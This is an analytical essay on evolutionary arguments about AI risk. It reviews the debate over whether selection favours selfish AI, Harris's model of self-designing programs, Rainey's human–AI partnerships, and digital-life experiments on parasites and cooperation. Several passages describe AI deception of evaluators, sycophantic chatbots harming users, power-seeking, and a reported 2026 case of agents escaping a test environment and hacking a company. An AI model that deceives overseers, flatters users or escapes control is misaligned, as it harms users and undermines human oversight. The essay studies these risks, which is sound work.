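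Boudry offers chess programs as a counterexample. Developers have selected them for strength for decades, and they now far outplay the best humans without having become harder to control. But a chess program only plays chess, and Boudry and Friederich themselves say that it has no conception of what it is or how it affects the world. They expect commercial incentives to produce systems that have this "situational awareness". The record of chess programs is weak evidence about those systems.

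Boudry also claims that greater ability doesn't bring a desire for power. Someone has to program the desire, he says, or thousands of generations of blind selection have to produce it. Other researchers expect power-seeking to arise through instrumental convergence, in which a system with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on and gather resources. Boudry considers this argument weak and speculative. But if it is correct, AI systems could seek power without any Darwinian process, even if the case against Hendrycks holds.

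### Judging by outward behaviour

In their July reply, Müller and colleagues stand by their warning about judging complex AI systems only by behaviour. Boudry answers that breeders worked this way for thousands of years without knowing the underlying genetics. This sometimes went wrong, and Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again.

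The precedent is reassuring only if the failures stay small. If an agent does something disastrous in one task out of 10,000, a developer who tests it on 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Every copy of the agent would have the same flaw, so customers would face about 100 disasters in the first million tasks, whereas a breeder who overlooks a vicious puppy has only one vicious dog.

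A system might also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI system would hide selfish aims from its breeders only if it already had such aims, so deception can't explain where selfishness comes from. That is true of deliberate concealment, but selection can also favour misleading behaviour that has no aim behind it, as Boudry accepts for moths with deceptive wing patterns. If some variants pass a test for reasons that don't carry over to ordinary use, the breeder will still copy them.

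### Deception and Drexler's objection

Müller's group says that current language models already show deceptive behaviour. Boudry attributes this to imitation. The models learned from human writing, so a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will continue the story. For deception to have a Darwinian origin, deceptive systems would have to leave more copies than honest ones over many generations, but he says developers select against deception by retraining models that deceive. Müller and colleagues answered in July that deception, whether it evolved or emerged from training, gives AI systems leverage over people and could help a system gain the ability to copy itself.

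In response, Boudry drew on the engineer Eric Drexler. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler had observed that researchers usually imagine highly advanced AI as the mind of a single rational agent, an abstraction first developed as an idealised model of human decision makers. In a later essay, which Boudry quotes, Drexler makes a similar criticism of applying evolutionary thinking to AI. He writes that machine learning selects parameters, architectures and training procedures, "not whole systems facing survival pressures".

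During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it does better on some measure. Developers also compare designs and training methods and keep what works. Neither process requires a system to stay alive or find resources, as an animal must, so it is not obvious how a drive to survive would develop. Drexler adds that a single AI product may consist of dozens of models that start up for a brief task and then stop, with no lasting entity to preserve.

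This is a good reason not to expect animal instincts in a language model. It is a weaker argument against Hendrycks, who is mainly concerned with what happens after training, when companies keep or retire whole models and customers choose between whole products. The short life of each running copy doesn't prevent this selection. Animals die too, but the information they pass on persists, as do an AI product's files and design.

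Drexler's point does not fully support Boudry's claim that a deployed model's future spread does not depend at all on how well it deceives anyone. Boudry argued earlier that developers select against deception when they see it. If so, a model that deceives them successfully avoids being selected against.

### How close the danger is

Müller's group thinks some current techniques are moving towards an ecosystem scenario. Its main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system that picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result. The agents can get better at modifying agents this way. Boudry objects that people chose the tests, which are sets of programming problems, and that success on them largely determines which agents produce offspring. He is right that this is still breeding. But a program now does the routine copying and choosing,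 so human control consists of setting the tests and being able to stop the process.

In the July reply, Müller and colleagues put more weight on the reports of AI systems copying themselves. A reader of Boudry's latest essay raised another case, from July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Agents that escape are out of control, but natural selection acts on them only if they keep making copies that inherit differences affecting their survival.

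The two sides also argued over a comparison with COVID-19. Müller and colleagues had asked in their *PNAS* paper whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus's lineage had undergone hundreds of millions of years of selection in the wild, while AI systems have always been under human control. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that people knew the routes by which such diseases emerge and could have regulated those routes more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone had mapped them all.

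### Facts and precaution

The last exchange was more about precaution than biology. Müller and colleagues appeal to the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They want regulators to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse.

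Boudry replies that caution also causes harm, including tens of thousands of premature deaths from fossil-fuel pollution that nuclear power could have prevented, and cases of blindness that a genetically modified rice could have prevented. He accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment, but he thinks many AI experts are naive about psychology and biology when they predict what AI systems will want. That criticism does not fit Müller and Szathmáry well, because they are evolutionary biologists.

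Two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 1% can still disagree about how many benefits of AI to give up to avoid it, and more evidence would not settle that disagreement. Evidence could settle whether more capable systems are harder to control, whether developers catch the deceptive ones, how near AI systems are to sustaining themselves without human help, and whether defenders could contain them. It could also settle what the choices of uncoordinated users favour, though whether a crowd of such users counts as a breeder is partly a matter of definition.

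The two sides are closer on policy than on theory. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-copying agents. The centralised control that Müller's group wants would presumably also restrict models that anyone can download and copy. Rana and Singh propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing checks that would examine the whole system around a model, not only the model. Regulators would still have to decide how much evolvability to allow.

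## The view that the outcome depends on how the population is organised

Hendrycks expects selection to push AI systems towards selfishness, while Boudry expects it to push them towards whatever traits their breeders want. Other researchers accept that selection acts on AI but don't think it has a built-in direction. Some of them think the outcome depends on which agents interact, which ones reproduce together and what people reward, while others think selfishness is the wrong thing to worry about.

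Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao state the second position in the title of their 2026 paper in *Philosophy of Science*, *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*. An AI system, such as a weapon that follows orders, can be dangerous without being selfish. Evidence that selection doesn't favour selfishness therefore would not show that evolving AI is safe.

### How grouping can reverse selection

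A calculation with invented numbers shows why organisation matters. A population has 200 agents, half of them cooperators and half cheats. Each agent leaves one copy plus twice the share of cooperators in its group, minus 0.2 if it cooperates. If all 200 are in one group, cooperators leave 1.8 copies each and cheats leave 2.0, so the cooperators' share falls from 50% to 47%.

Now put the same agents into two groups of 100:

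| | Cooperators before | Cheats before | Cooperators after | Cheats after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly cooperative group | 80 | 20 | 192 | 52 |
| Mostly cheating group | 20 | 80 | 24 | 112 |
| Both groups | 100 | 100 | 216 | 164 |

Cheats increase their share of each group, yet cooperators rise to 57% of the whole population because the more cooperative group grows much faster. If the groups stay separate, cheats eventually take over both. Cooperators persist only if the groups break up and re-form in a way that brings cooperators together again.

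AI agents might be unusually good at keeping out cheats. If they could read one another's code, they could recognise cheats and exclude them. Animal groups produce new cheats by mutation, whereas an AI agent with a goal has a reason to make sure any agents it creates share that goal. But a neural network's code is mostly a very long list of numbers, and reading it doesn't directly reveal what the network will do. Hendrycks could also accept all of this, since he already expects the most successful groups to contain no humans.

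### Selection for AI that cares about people

An agent can be selfish in the evolutionary sense without having selfish motives. If people keep and copy the AI systems that seem to care about them, and switch off the ones that don't, systems that care about people are copied more. Selection would then favour unselfish motives.

Those who expect selection to favour selfishness can reply that a selfish agent would pretend to care and, like Hendrycks's rule-breaking agent, exploit people only when it could get away with it. But faking concern takes patience, an understanding of its own situation and skill at deception, and people may be able to remove selfish agents before they have all three. Even if the fakers do as well as the agents that really care, we have no reason to expect selection to make the fakers outnumber them.

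A second reply is that an agent that uses some of its resources to help people will lose to one that uses everything to copy itself. A caring agent could get around this by competing as hard as the others and helping people afterwards. It could also break rules when that served people's interests. Caring agents could therefore survive, but this isn't very comforting, because they might behave much like selfish ones while the competition lasted.

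The argument also assumes that people can tell care from flattery. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich that selection does not give AI a desire to dominate people, but warns that sycophantic chatbots validate users' unrealistic beliefs and unhealthy emotions. It cites cases in which chatbots encouraged people who went on to develop psychosis or kill themselves. A chatbot that pleases its users in this way can harm them without any wish to exploit them.

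Hendrycks (2024) wrote in a set of slides that "some amount of misalignment is inevitable given natural selection," which is compatible with this view. A system is misaligned if it does something other than what people want or need from it, so a system that flatters people can be misaligned.

### Cowen's request for a model

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen objected that Hendrycks had offered verbal arguments, although evolutionary biology and economics are full of mathematical models. Cowen wanted to see a model, given that Hendrycks had publicly put the probability of doom above 80%.

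The first was that people, at least early on, will reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them, as when users preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. He doubted that most people want ruthless assistants, since he doesn't look for ruthlessness when he hires. He thought the main question was whether many such separate choices would add up to a tolerably cooperative system.

The second was that people can offer AI systems contracts. Economists study how a "principal", such as an employer, can motivate an "agent" whose effort is hard to observe. Suppose a job worth 100 succeeds half the time if the agent coasts and 80% of the time if it works hard, and hard work costs the agent 10. An agent on a fixed wage will coast. If it instead buys the job for a flat price and keeps the proceeds, hard work brings in 30 more on average, so it will work hard if it cares only about its average payoff. An agent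 that dislikes risk would demand compensation, so the employer would usually offer it a smaller stake and get less effort. Cowen added that people might stop investing in AI systems that didn't work at all, which is again a form of selection.

Hendrycks's side can challenge two requirements of such contracts. The employer must be able to tell whether the job succeeded, which is difficult if the agent can fake results. The employer must also control something the agent wants, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) expresses the same doubt as Hendrycks that humans will have much to offer, since involving us in decisions would only slow advanced AI systems. Cowen limited both of his assumptions to an early period, so the disagreement is partly about how long that period will last.

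### A model in which people allocate the resources

In 2026 the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris published a model that includes Cowen's first assumption in a simple form. In the model of Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, people decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, but the programs design those descendants themselves. The amount of program n in the next generation is

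y_n(t + 1) = Σ_m Q_nm f_m y_m(t)

Here y_m(t) is the current amount of program m, f_m is the fitness people assign to it, and Q_nm is the probability that m designs n as its successor. People control f but not Q, so they can refuse to run a new design but don't choose what the designs will be.

Average fitness need not rise, because a program can do well itself but design poor successors. If program A triples in the first generation but its descendants only replace themselves, its line is three times its original size after three generations. If program B and all its descendants grow by half each generation, B's line is 3.4 times its original size by then and still growing. Harris calls a line's long-run growth factor per generation its lineage exponent, which eventually matters more than a program's immediate success.

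Fitness does climb to the highest reachable level under the further assumptions that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, one that makes only exact copies of itself. Locked copies preserve the fitness the population has reached, even if newer designs turn out worse.

Harris then considers people who can be fooled. Suppose capability adds at most 10 points to a program's fitness and deceiving the evaluators adds at most 5. The best honest program scores 10, while an equally capable program that also deceives the evaluators can score 15. If such a program is reachable, selection will favour both capability and deception. Cowen's assumption that people copy what pleases them therefore doesn't guarantee a good outcome.

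The hard part of the mathematics is proving that fitness reaches its maximum. The result about deception then follows almost directly from the assumption that deception adds to fitness. If evaluators caught deceptive programs and deducted more points than the deception had gained, the fittest programs would be honest. We therefore need evidence about real evaluators to know whether deception adds to fitness.

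Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgement. Programs could then no longer reproduce by charming an evaluator, though selection would still favour only what the task can measure. He also points out that a high average is not enough if a single bad program could cause a catastrophe.

The model provides little evidence about cooperation, because its programs don't communicate or adjust to one another, and a program's fitness doesn't depend on which others are present. This means no program can live off its neighbours either. The model also has one fitness function instead of many users with different preferences, so Cowen's main question remains open.

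### Humans and AI as joint units of selection

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey proposes a more radical form of organisation. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) starts from the fact that separate organisms have sometimes merged into a new kind of individual. The complex cells of plants and animals, for example, began as a partnership between two microbes. Once neither partner can leave descendants without the other, neither gains by harming the other. The partners don't have to be related, whereas under Hamilton's rule for kin they do.

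Rainey thinks outside conditions can start this process by forcing partners to reproduce together, and he illustrates it with an experiment by Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell. They put equal numbers of red and green bacteria into 60 small wells. The two strains differed only in a fluorescent protein, but the green one grew faster. Every 48 hours they chose 30 of the 60 communities, moved two samples of about 100 cells from each into fresh wells, and discarded the rest. When they chose at random, the green strain had taken over every community after 35 rounds, but both strains persisted when they chose the communities closest to an even mix, which looked yellow.

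This is good evidence that selection among groups can overcome an advantage within groups, since the strains and growing conditions were the same in both cases. But it was also breeding, because people chose the colour they wanted and eliminated half the communities every two days. The red and green cells had not formed a partnership, though Rainey expects, based on theoretical models, that one will evolve if the selection continues.

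For humans and AI, Rainey imagines a law that requires everyone to have a personal AI device, with the contents of parents' devices copied to their children's. Pairs of people and devices would then vary, reproduce and pass on their traits together. An AI that made its owner less likely to raise children would leave fewer copies of itself. Something similar already happens informally when parents hand down phones, apps and subscriptions. Rainey accepts that people have long passed on tools such as hammers, but he thinks AI is different because it can learn from its user and respond immediately.

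Software can also spread in other ways, which is a problem for this proposal. Rainey says that humans and their gut microbes would evolve as a unit if babies got the microbes only from their mothers and no others arrived later. The equivalent rule for AI would forbid people from downloading a stranger's assistant. Without it, an AI could spread through millions of households whether or not its users had children. If developers revised an AI every six months, it would also have 50 chances in a human generation of 25 years to adapt to something other than the family's welfare.

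Rainey sees risks in the merger. In 2023 he worried that states or religious groups would tamper with what parents' devices passed on. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), he adds that if AI lineages reproduced independently, their interests could diverge from ours, and keeping the partnership together would take policing, sanctions or the ability to choose partners.

Even a stable partnership could leave people worse off. Mitochondria, which supply energy in our cells, descend from free-living bacteria that lost most of their genes and came under the control of the cell nucleus. Rainey warns that humans could end up in a similar position, essential but subordinate. He also describes a version that wouldn't be limited by the length of a human generation. A company could store its routines, knowledge and decision-making in an AI system, then copy the system to start new companies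 that recruit new people. Competition would favour the combinations of business and AI that copied themselves most reliably, and those businesses might keep only the employees who complied with the AI's decisions.

This weakens the link between cooperation and safety. The AI in such a company could have no selfish aim and serve the whole combination well, while the people who work there lost control over their work.

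Hendrycks's more general objection to relying on good organisation is that it may not last. Selfish AI systems are more likely to take control away from people, who would then be less able to stop selfish behaviour from spreading.

### The disputed questions

The three views lead to different expectations on five questions that evidence can address. The table simplifies these expectations, and no author has committed to every entry in a column.

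| Question | Competition favours selfishness | People breed AI systems | Organisation decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do cheats arise without anyone designing them? | Yes, reliably, once systems copy themselves | Yes in feral systems, but breeders can weed them out | Only where one agent can live off another |
| Does cooperation withstand cheats? | Perhaps among AI agents, but not for long between AI and humans | Yes, while people remove the cheats | Yes, if cooperators mostly interact or reproduce with one another |
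| Does selection build sophisticated agents? | Yes, including skilled deceivers | Yes, where people select for ability | Only where sophistication repays its cost |
| Do people who control copying get the traits they want? | Not if agents can fool them or competitors limit their choices | Mostly, if customers, courts and regulators penalise danger | It depends on what they reward and can detect |
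| Do AI populations resemble the experiments? | Increasingly, as people lose control of copying | Not while people control copying | Only where agents interact and reproduce in similar ways |

Experiments with digital organisms are most informative about cheats and cooperation, but they can also show whether selection makes programs more complex or strips them down so that they copy faster. This matters to the argument about caring AI because a very simple agent couldn't fake concern for people. We need cases where someone chose a score and then examined what evolved to earn it to find out whether human selectors get what they want. We also need to know how companies and users copy, alter and delete their agents to judge how closely AI populations resemble any of these experiments.

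## Whether cheats arise without being designed in

Müller's group says that cheats and parasites "reliably" evolve once systems copy themselves selfishly. The best-known evidence for this comes from Tierra. Ray labelled the programs there by the number of instructions in their genomes. Over about a billion instructions executed by the system, he found these types:

| Length | Type | How it reproduces |
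|---|---|---|
| 80 | Ancestor | Copies itself |
| 45 | Parasite | Runs a neighbour's copying routine |
| 79 | Resistant host | Copies itself and resists the 45-instruction parasite |
| 51 | New parasite | Gets round the resistance |
| 80 | Hyper-parasite | Copies itself and takes over the processors of parasites |
| 61 | Social program | Reproduces only beside similar programs |
| 27 | Cheat | Exploits the help that social programs give one another |

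### How a parasite uses its host

A single flipped bit can produce the first parasite. The ancestor marks places in its code with patterns of four do-nothing instructions, each either a 0 or a 1. The pattern 1100 marks its copying routine, and 1110 marks the end of the program. If an error turns the third digit of 1100 into a 1, the mutant has an end marker in the middle of its code. It then measures itself as 45 instructions long instead of 80 and copies only those 45 into its offspring, which therefore lacks the copying routine.

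Alone in memory, this offspring can't reproduce. Near an ancestor, it can:

1. It measures itself and obtains a free block of memory, as the ancestor does. Its processor's registers, the slots that hold the numbers a processor is working on, now contain its address and length.
2. It calls the routine marked 1100. Because the parasite has no such routine, the search for the pattern ends in the ancestor's code.
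3. The parasite's instruction pointer moves there and runs the copying loop, which copies whatever program the registers point to. That program is the parasite.
4. The routine sends the pointer back to the parasite, which releases its offspring.

The parasite runs the borrowed routine on its own processor time, so the host can go on copying itself. Ray writes that parasites do their hosts no direct harm except as competitors, but they are strong competitors. The ancestor uses about 10 processor cycles to copy each instruction, so a program 35 instructions shorter saves about 350 of the more than 800 cycles needed per offspring. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run, which is early given that the ancestor's descendants need about 400,000 instructions just to fill the memory.

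A parasite can reproduce only if a host's copying routine lies within its search range. Suppose every parasite has four neighbours in range, and hosts are scattered at random. If half of all programs are hosts, only 6% of parasites have no host in range, but if one program in ten is a host, 66% have none. The reaper tends to delete these parasites early because their failed calls count as errors. The hosts then recover, which gives the remaining parasites more hosts to use.

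Ray tested this by switching off mutation and growing the two types together. Their numbers rose and fell in turn, as the numbers of predators and prey do in the Lotka–Volterra equations of ecology. He also had to require every program to produce exact copies of itself. Parasites copy sloppily, moving pieces of code between programs, and this causes evolution even without mutation.

### Defences and new exploits

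Some programs of length 79 resisted the parasite. A parasite that Ray placed between two of them reproduced a little and then disappeared, whereas the same parasite coexisted indefinitely with the ancestor. In runs that evolved freely, programs of length 79 dominated for long periods while parasites kept appearing and failing to spread.

Occasionally a parasite of length 51 overcame the hosts' resistance. The one that Ray tested was a direct descendant of the 45-instruction parasite, with seven instructions in place of one. He also tested 14 other genotypes of the same length against the resistant hosts, and none could invade. So overcoming the resistance took a particular change that most variants of that length lacked.

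The hyper-parasite differs from the ancestor in 19 of its 80 instructions. When a parasite runs the hyper-parasite's copying routine, the parasite's instruction pointer continues into the hyper-parasite's reproduction loop instead of returning to the parasite. The code there measures the hyper-parasite again. Because the parasite's processor is running this code, the hyper-parasite's address and length are written into the parasite's registers. From then on, the parasite's processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite.

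The hyper-parasite can also reproduce without a victim. Its trap catches only programs that try to use its code, so it works as a defence, but it also gives the hyper-parasite extra processor time. This is closer than simple parasitism to the manipulation that Müller's group expects, because one program makes another's processor work for it.

Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction and left a population of closely related programs. Social programs of length 61 then took over. To return to its beginning, each of these programs jumps to a pattern at the end of its genome. If a similar program sits just before it in memory, the jump lands at the end of that neighbour and execution continues into the beginning of the program that jumped. Without such a neighbour, the jump fails and the program can't reproduce. This arrangement lets the programs use shorter markers, which helps make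 them 24% smaller than the ancestor.

The 27-instruction programs fit the definition of a cheat most closely. They sit between two social programs and capture the instruction pointer as it passes from one to the other. They evolved to exploit the social programs' cooperation while contributing nothing to it.

Tierra is strong evidence that cheats can arise without being designed in, because Ray traced how the programs worked and tested several of the pairings separately. It is weaker evidence of how often they arise, since he calls the first parasites typical but describes the later stages mostly through individual examples.

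He also studied this ecology in detail only in runs where selection favoured small programs. If processor time were proportional to length, a 45-instruction parasite would get only 56% as much as its 80-instruction host, which would cancel most of what it gains by being shorter.

Running a neighbour's code can help cooperating programs as well as parasites. Ray cut the ancestor into two incomplete programs, of lengths 46 and 64, which could not reproduce separately but did so together. He did not know whether such a partnership had ever evolved on its own.

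### Parasites that researchers supply

Avida's design rules out parasites like Tierra's, so researchers add a different kind, which Fortuna and colleagues describe. These parasites live inside a host and take its processor cycles, so they do more direct harm than Tierra's did. Under one common rule, a parasite can infect a host only if they perform at least one logic task in common. Hosts can therefore evolve resistance by changing which tasks they perform, and parasites can evolve to perform the new tasks too.

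An experiment may start with one type of host and one type of parasite, which then evolve into a network of many types. Under the right conditions, a parasitic relationship can even come to benefit both sides. These experiments show how hosts and parasites change each other, but because they start with a parasite, they can't show whether one would have appeared on its own.

Predators in Avida are an intermediate case. Researchers provide an instruction that kills a neighbouring organism and gives the attacker resources in proportion to what the victim had accumulated. The first organisms don't carry this instruction, and predators evolve from them when a mutation inserts it. The researchers don't write the predators themselves, but they make it possible for mutation to produce them, as Ray's rules did for parasites.

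### Replicators from random code

Tierra and Avida both start with a program that a person wrote. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started with random bytes. Its soup held 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each, in an extended version of a minimalist programming language. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values were instructions. In each round, or epoch, the system paired programs at random, joined each pair into one 128-byte tape, ran it from the beginning, and cut it in half again. The experimenters did not score programs and never added or removed any. A program could copy itself only by overwriting its partner.

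Self-replicators took over the soup within 16,000 epochs in 40% of 1,000 runs. When the team removed mutation and fixed the sequence of pairings, they took over in about 50% of runs. In another 1,000 runs of 128 epochs each, only three ended in a takeover. The team concluded that replicators came mainly from programs rewriting themselves and one another, and only rarely from a lucky starting population.

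In a follow-up, *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) from the same Google group revised this explanation. The 2024 team had recognised replicators by their takeover, when repeated code filled the soup and made it easy to compress. The 2026 team used a test that can identify a single replicator. In a slightly different version of the language, they found the first one after checking an average of 5 million programs, compared with 29 million when they generated programs completely at random. When they made about half of the random bytes instructions, it took only 450,000.

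So interaction between programs is not an especially good way of finding replicators, though replicators can't spread without it. The 40% figure also counts only takeovers, so it misses replicators that died out early. When Agüera y Arcas and his colleagues put one handwritten replicator into a random soup, it led to a takeover within 128 epochs only 22% of the time.

Whether replicators arise also depends on the programming language. In a version of Forth, they took over within 1,000 epochs in almost every run. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, the team saw none arise in billions of executions, although a handwritten one spread readily. The shortest replicator they could write in SUBLEQ was 60 bytes long, but none arose in a variant that allowed one of 25 bytes either. So in some systems, self-copying, which natural selection requires, has not appeared in the runs tried so far.

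### Selfishness without cheating

The replicators in these soups are clearly selfish in the evolutionary sense, because each new copy destroys another program. But they aren't cheats, since they use their own copying code and the programs they destroy weren't cooperating.

The 2024 paper describes replicators competing, replacing one another and coexisting in "symbiotic ecosystems", but it doesn't describe parasites like Ray's. In one run it traces closely, zeros, which make loops stop, could disable the first replicator. After a period of "zero-poisoning", a new family of replicators took over. The first replicator failed because of a flaw in its own design, which didn't require another program to live off it.

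In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) ran 524,288 random programs, each 32 bytes long, in the machine code of the Z80, a real microprocessor. They added a task by giving programs that correctly evaluated a polynomial more chances to interact with others. But however well a program did the task, if it couldn't copy itself, it was eventually replaced by one that could.

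The first successful replicators used all 32 bytes for copying, and as they spread, the number of solved tasks fell. It recovered only when shorter replicators left room for other code. For a time, then, programs that only copied themselves outcompeted more useful ones.

No parasites have been reported in these soups, even though a program can read, run and overwrite everything on the joined tape. Access to another program's copying code therefore isn't enough for parasites to arise. Tierra gives a parasite an empty block for its offspring, but the joined tape holds only two programs, so a parasite's copy would have to overwrite its host. The parasite could persist only if new hosts kept replacing those it destroyed. Dropping the copying code also wouldn't make a program shorter, because all programs have the same fixed length.

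Parasites may also have gone undetected. A measure based on compression shows that something is spreading, but not how it reproduces. Knierim and colleagues tested each candidate by pairing it with random bytes, so their test would miss a program that could reproduce only with a replicator's help.

An older system suggests that a random start doesn't rule out parasites. In the 1950s, the mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli ran populations of simple numerical organisms on an early computer. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) compares them closely with the programs of *Computational Life*, because in both systems self-replicating structures arose from local rules without anyone designing them. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* (Solé, Kempes and colleagues, 2024) reports that parasites evolved rapidly in Barricelli's system.

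### The conditions that parasites need

Parasites appeared even faster in Stringmol than in Tierra. A Stringmol program reproduces only when another program attaches to it and copies it. Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021), in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, started with a handwritten replicator 65 instructions long, and short parasites arose almost immediately. These parasites keep the part that lets a replicator attach to them but lose the part that would let them copy others. Colizzi and Hogeweg (2016), in *Parasites Sustain and Enhance RNA-Like Replicators through Spatial Self-Organisation*, describe copying others as altruistic, and a program that does it can easily end up copying one that doesn't copy it in return.

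*Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites* (Koonin, Wolf and Katsnelson, 2017) gives a general argument for why cheats arise among genomes. A simple replicator needs instructions for building a copier and a signal by which the copier recognises what to copy. If the signal is separate from the instructions, a mutation can delete some of the instructions and leave the signal intact. The shortened genome can't build a copier, but other genomes' copiers still recognise it. They also finish copying it sooner because it is shorter, so it spreads.

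This explains Stringmol directly. Tierra fits less exactly, since its parasite has to measure itself and call the host's routine, but it can still drop the routine and have offspring. The four systems compare as follows:

| | Tierra with equal turns | Stringmol | Standard Avida | Soups of random code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a program benefit from another's copying code? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, on the joined tape |
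| Does losing its own copying code speed up its reproduction? | Yes | Yes | No, it can't reproduce at all | No, because length is fixed |
| Does the host survive? | Yes | Yes | Does not arise | Probably not, as the copy needs its space |
| Did parasites appear without design? | Yes, typically early | Yes, almost at once | No, researchers add them | None described |

Müller's group is right that parasites evolve reliably in some very simple systems, but self-copying alone isn't enough. A program must be able to benefit from another's copying machinery, gain something by losing its own, and find enough hosts to persist. Mutation must also be able to produce the change, as in Tierra, where changing one bit was enough.

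These systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much each condition contributes. The cleanest test would be to run Tierra twice, once as Ray designed it and once with a rule against running a neighbour's code, and leave everything else unchanged.

Solé and colleagues claim more broadly that parasites are "a universal outcome" of the evolution of complex adaptive systems. They cite Barricelli's organisms, Tierra and artificial chemistries, in which simple objects react to make new ones. They also use Avida experiments to show that parasites increase diversity. The experiments support that point, but they are not evidence that parasites always appear, because the researchers supplied the parasites.

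### Populations that lose their parasites

Parasites can also die out after they appear, sometimes because they destroy their hosts. In early Stringmol experiments, where any program could meet any other, fast-copying parasites drove whole populations to extinction. Hickinbotham and colleagues later placed the programs on a grid, which let some populations survive, but 12 of 20 runs still ended in extinction.

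In the mathematical models of *Stable coevolutionary regimes for genetic parasites and their hosts*, hosts and parasites can coexist in a steady balance only if they reproduce in sufficiently different ways, as when limited room in the environment holds back the host's reproduction but not the parasite's. Tierra's hosts and parasites compete for the same memory, and Ray observed repeating cycles between them instead of a steady balance.

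Hosts can also suppress parasites for a time. In one Stringmol run, replicators evolved a series of checks that a partner had to pass before they would copy it. A parasite could pass only if it carried most of the same code, which left it hardly shorter than a replicator. Parasitic reactions fell to 323 out of 5,671, or about 6%. With so few parasites left, the checks brought little benefit but still took time to run. Simpler replicators took over, and parasites became common again.

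The new parasites in these experiments came from mutated replicators, not from surviving lines of parasites. Removing every parasite would therefore help only temporarily if the replicators could still produce new ones.

Koonin and colleagues expect this kind of relapse. They argue that a genome would be fully protected if the copier checked all of it, because any deletion would then prevent copying. But while there are no parasites, such thorough checking is a burden with no benefit, so variants that check less will spread, and parasites will eventually exploit them. Populations can therefore stay free of parasites only for a while.

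This conclusion depends on the genome encoding the protection, so that mutation can weaken it and selection can favour the weaker version. Avida's rule against running a neighbour's code is part of the simulated computer. The organisms spend no processor time enforcing it and no mutation can remove it, so parasites like Tierra's cannot evolve while the experimenters keep the rule.

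## Whether local interaction sustains cooperation

Some Stringmol populations survived their parasites once the programs were placed on a grid. A grid is a simple form of spatial structure, an arrangement in which organisms interact and place offspring mainly near themselves. Mathematical models explain how spatial structure can protect cooperators and why it sometimes doesn't.

### Why cheats win in a well-mixed population

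The usual model of cheating is a game called the prisoner's dilemma. In a common version, a cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a larger benefit b, while a cheat pays nothing and gives nothing. If b is 5 and c is 1, the payoffs are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator receives | b − c = 4 | −c = −1 |
| Cheat receives | b = 5 | 0 |

Two cooperators do better than two cheats, but a cheat gets 1 more than a cooperator would, whatever the partner does. In a well-mixed population, both types meet cooperators equally often. If 60% of the population cooperates, a cheat receives 3 on average and a cooperator receives 2. If only 10% cooperates, the averages are 0.5 and −0.5. The difference is always c, which is 1 here, so a larger benefit doesn't reduce the cheats' advantage. If payoffs determine how many copies each type leaves, cooperators go extinct under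 the replicator dynamics, as *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* explains.

### How clusters resist cheats

Spatial structure affects which agents interact. If offspring stay near their parents, cooperators end up beside other cooperators, and most cheats end up beside other cheats.

Martin Nowak and Robert May showed in 1992 that local interaction can be enough to keep cooperators alive, even if individuals have no memory and can't choose their partners. *Evolutionary games and spatial chaos*, a blog post named after their paper, provides code to repeat the simulation. Each cell of a square grid holds a cooperator or a cheat, which plays with its eight neighbours and, in the main version, with itself. A cooperator scores 1 for every cooperator it meets, a cheat scores a larger amount, T, and neither scores anything for meeting a cheat. Every cell then adopts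 the strategy of the highest scorer among itself and its neighbours.

The outcome depends on the shape of the border between cooperators and cheats. Along a straight border, each cooperator meets six cooperators, counting itself, and scores 6. The cheat opposite meets only three and scores 3T, so the cooperators advance if T is less than 2. Cheats do better at corners. In a three-by-three block of cheats surrounded by cooperators, each corner cheat meets five cooperators and scores 5T. Cooperators just beyond the border score 9, so cheats spread from the corners if T is more than 1.8.

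When T is between 1.8 and 2, cooperators can therefore advance along straight borders while cheats advance from corners. Nowak and May found that both types persisted indefinitely in shifting patterns across the grid, with cooperators making up about 32% of the population on average.

Clustering protects cooperators in the spatial prisoner's dilemma only if they give up little compared with what their partners gain, according to EvoLudo, an online tutorial by the mathematician Christoph Hauert.

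### How large the benefit must be

Hisashi Ohtsuki and colleagues worked out in 2006 how large the benefit has to be. They considered networks in which every individual has k neighbours and plays the prisoner's dilemma with each of them. From time to time a random individual dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the gap, with better chances for those that have higher payoffs. In this case, selection favours cooperation if

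b/c > k

"Favours" means that a single cooperator is more likely to take over the population than a single mutant whose trait has no effect on reproduction. The rule assumes that the population is much larger than k and that the game has only a small effect on reproduction.

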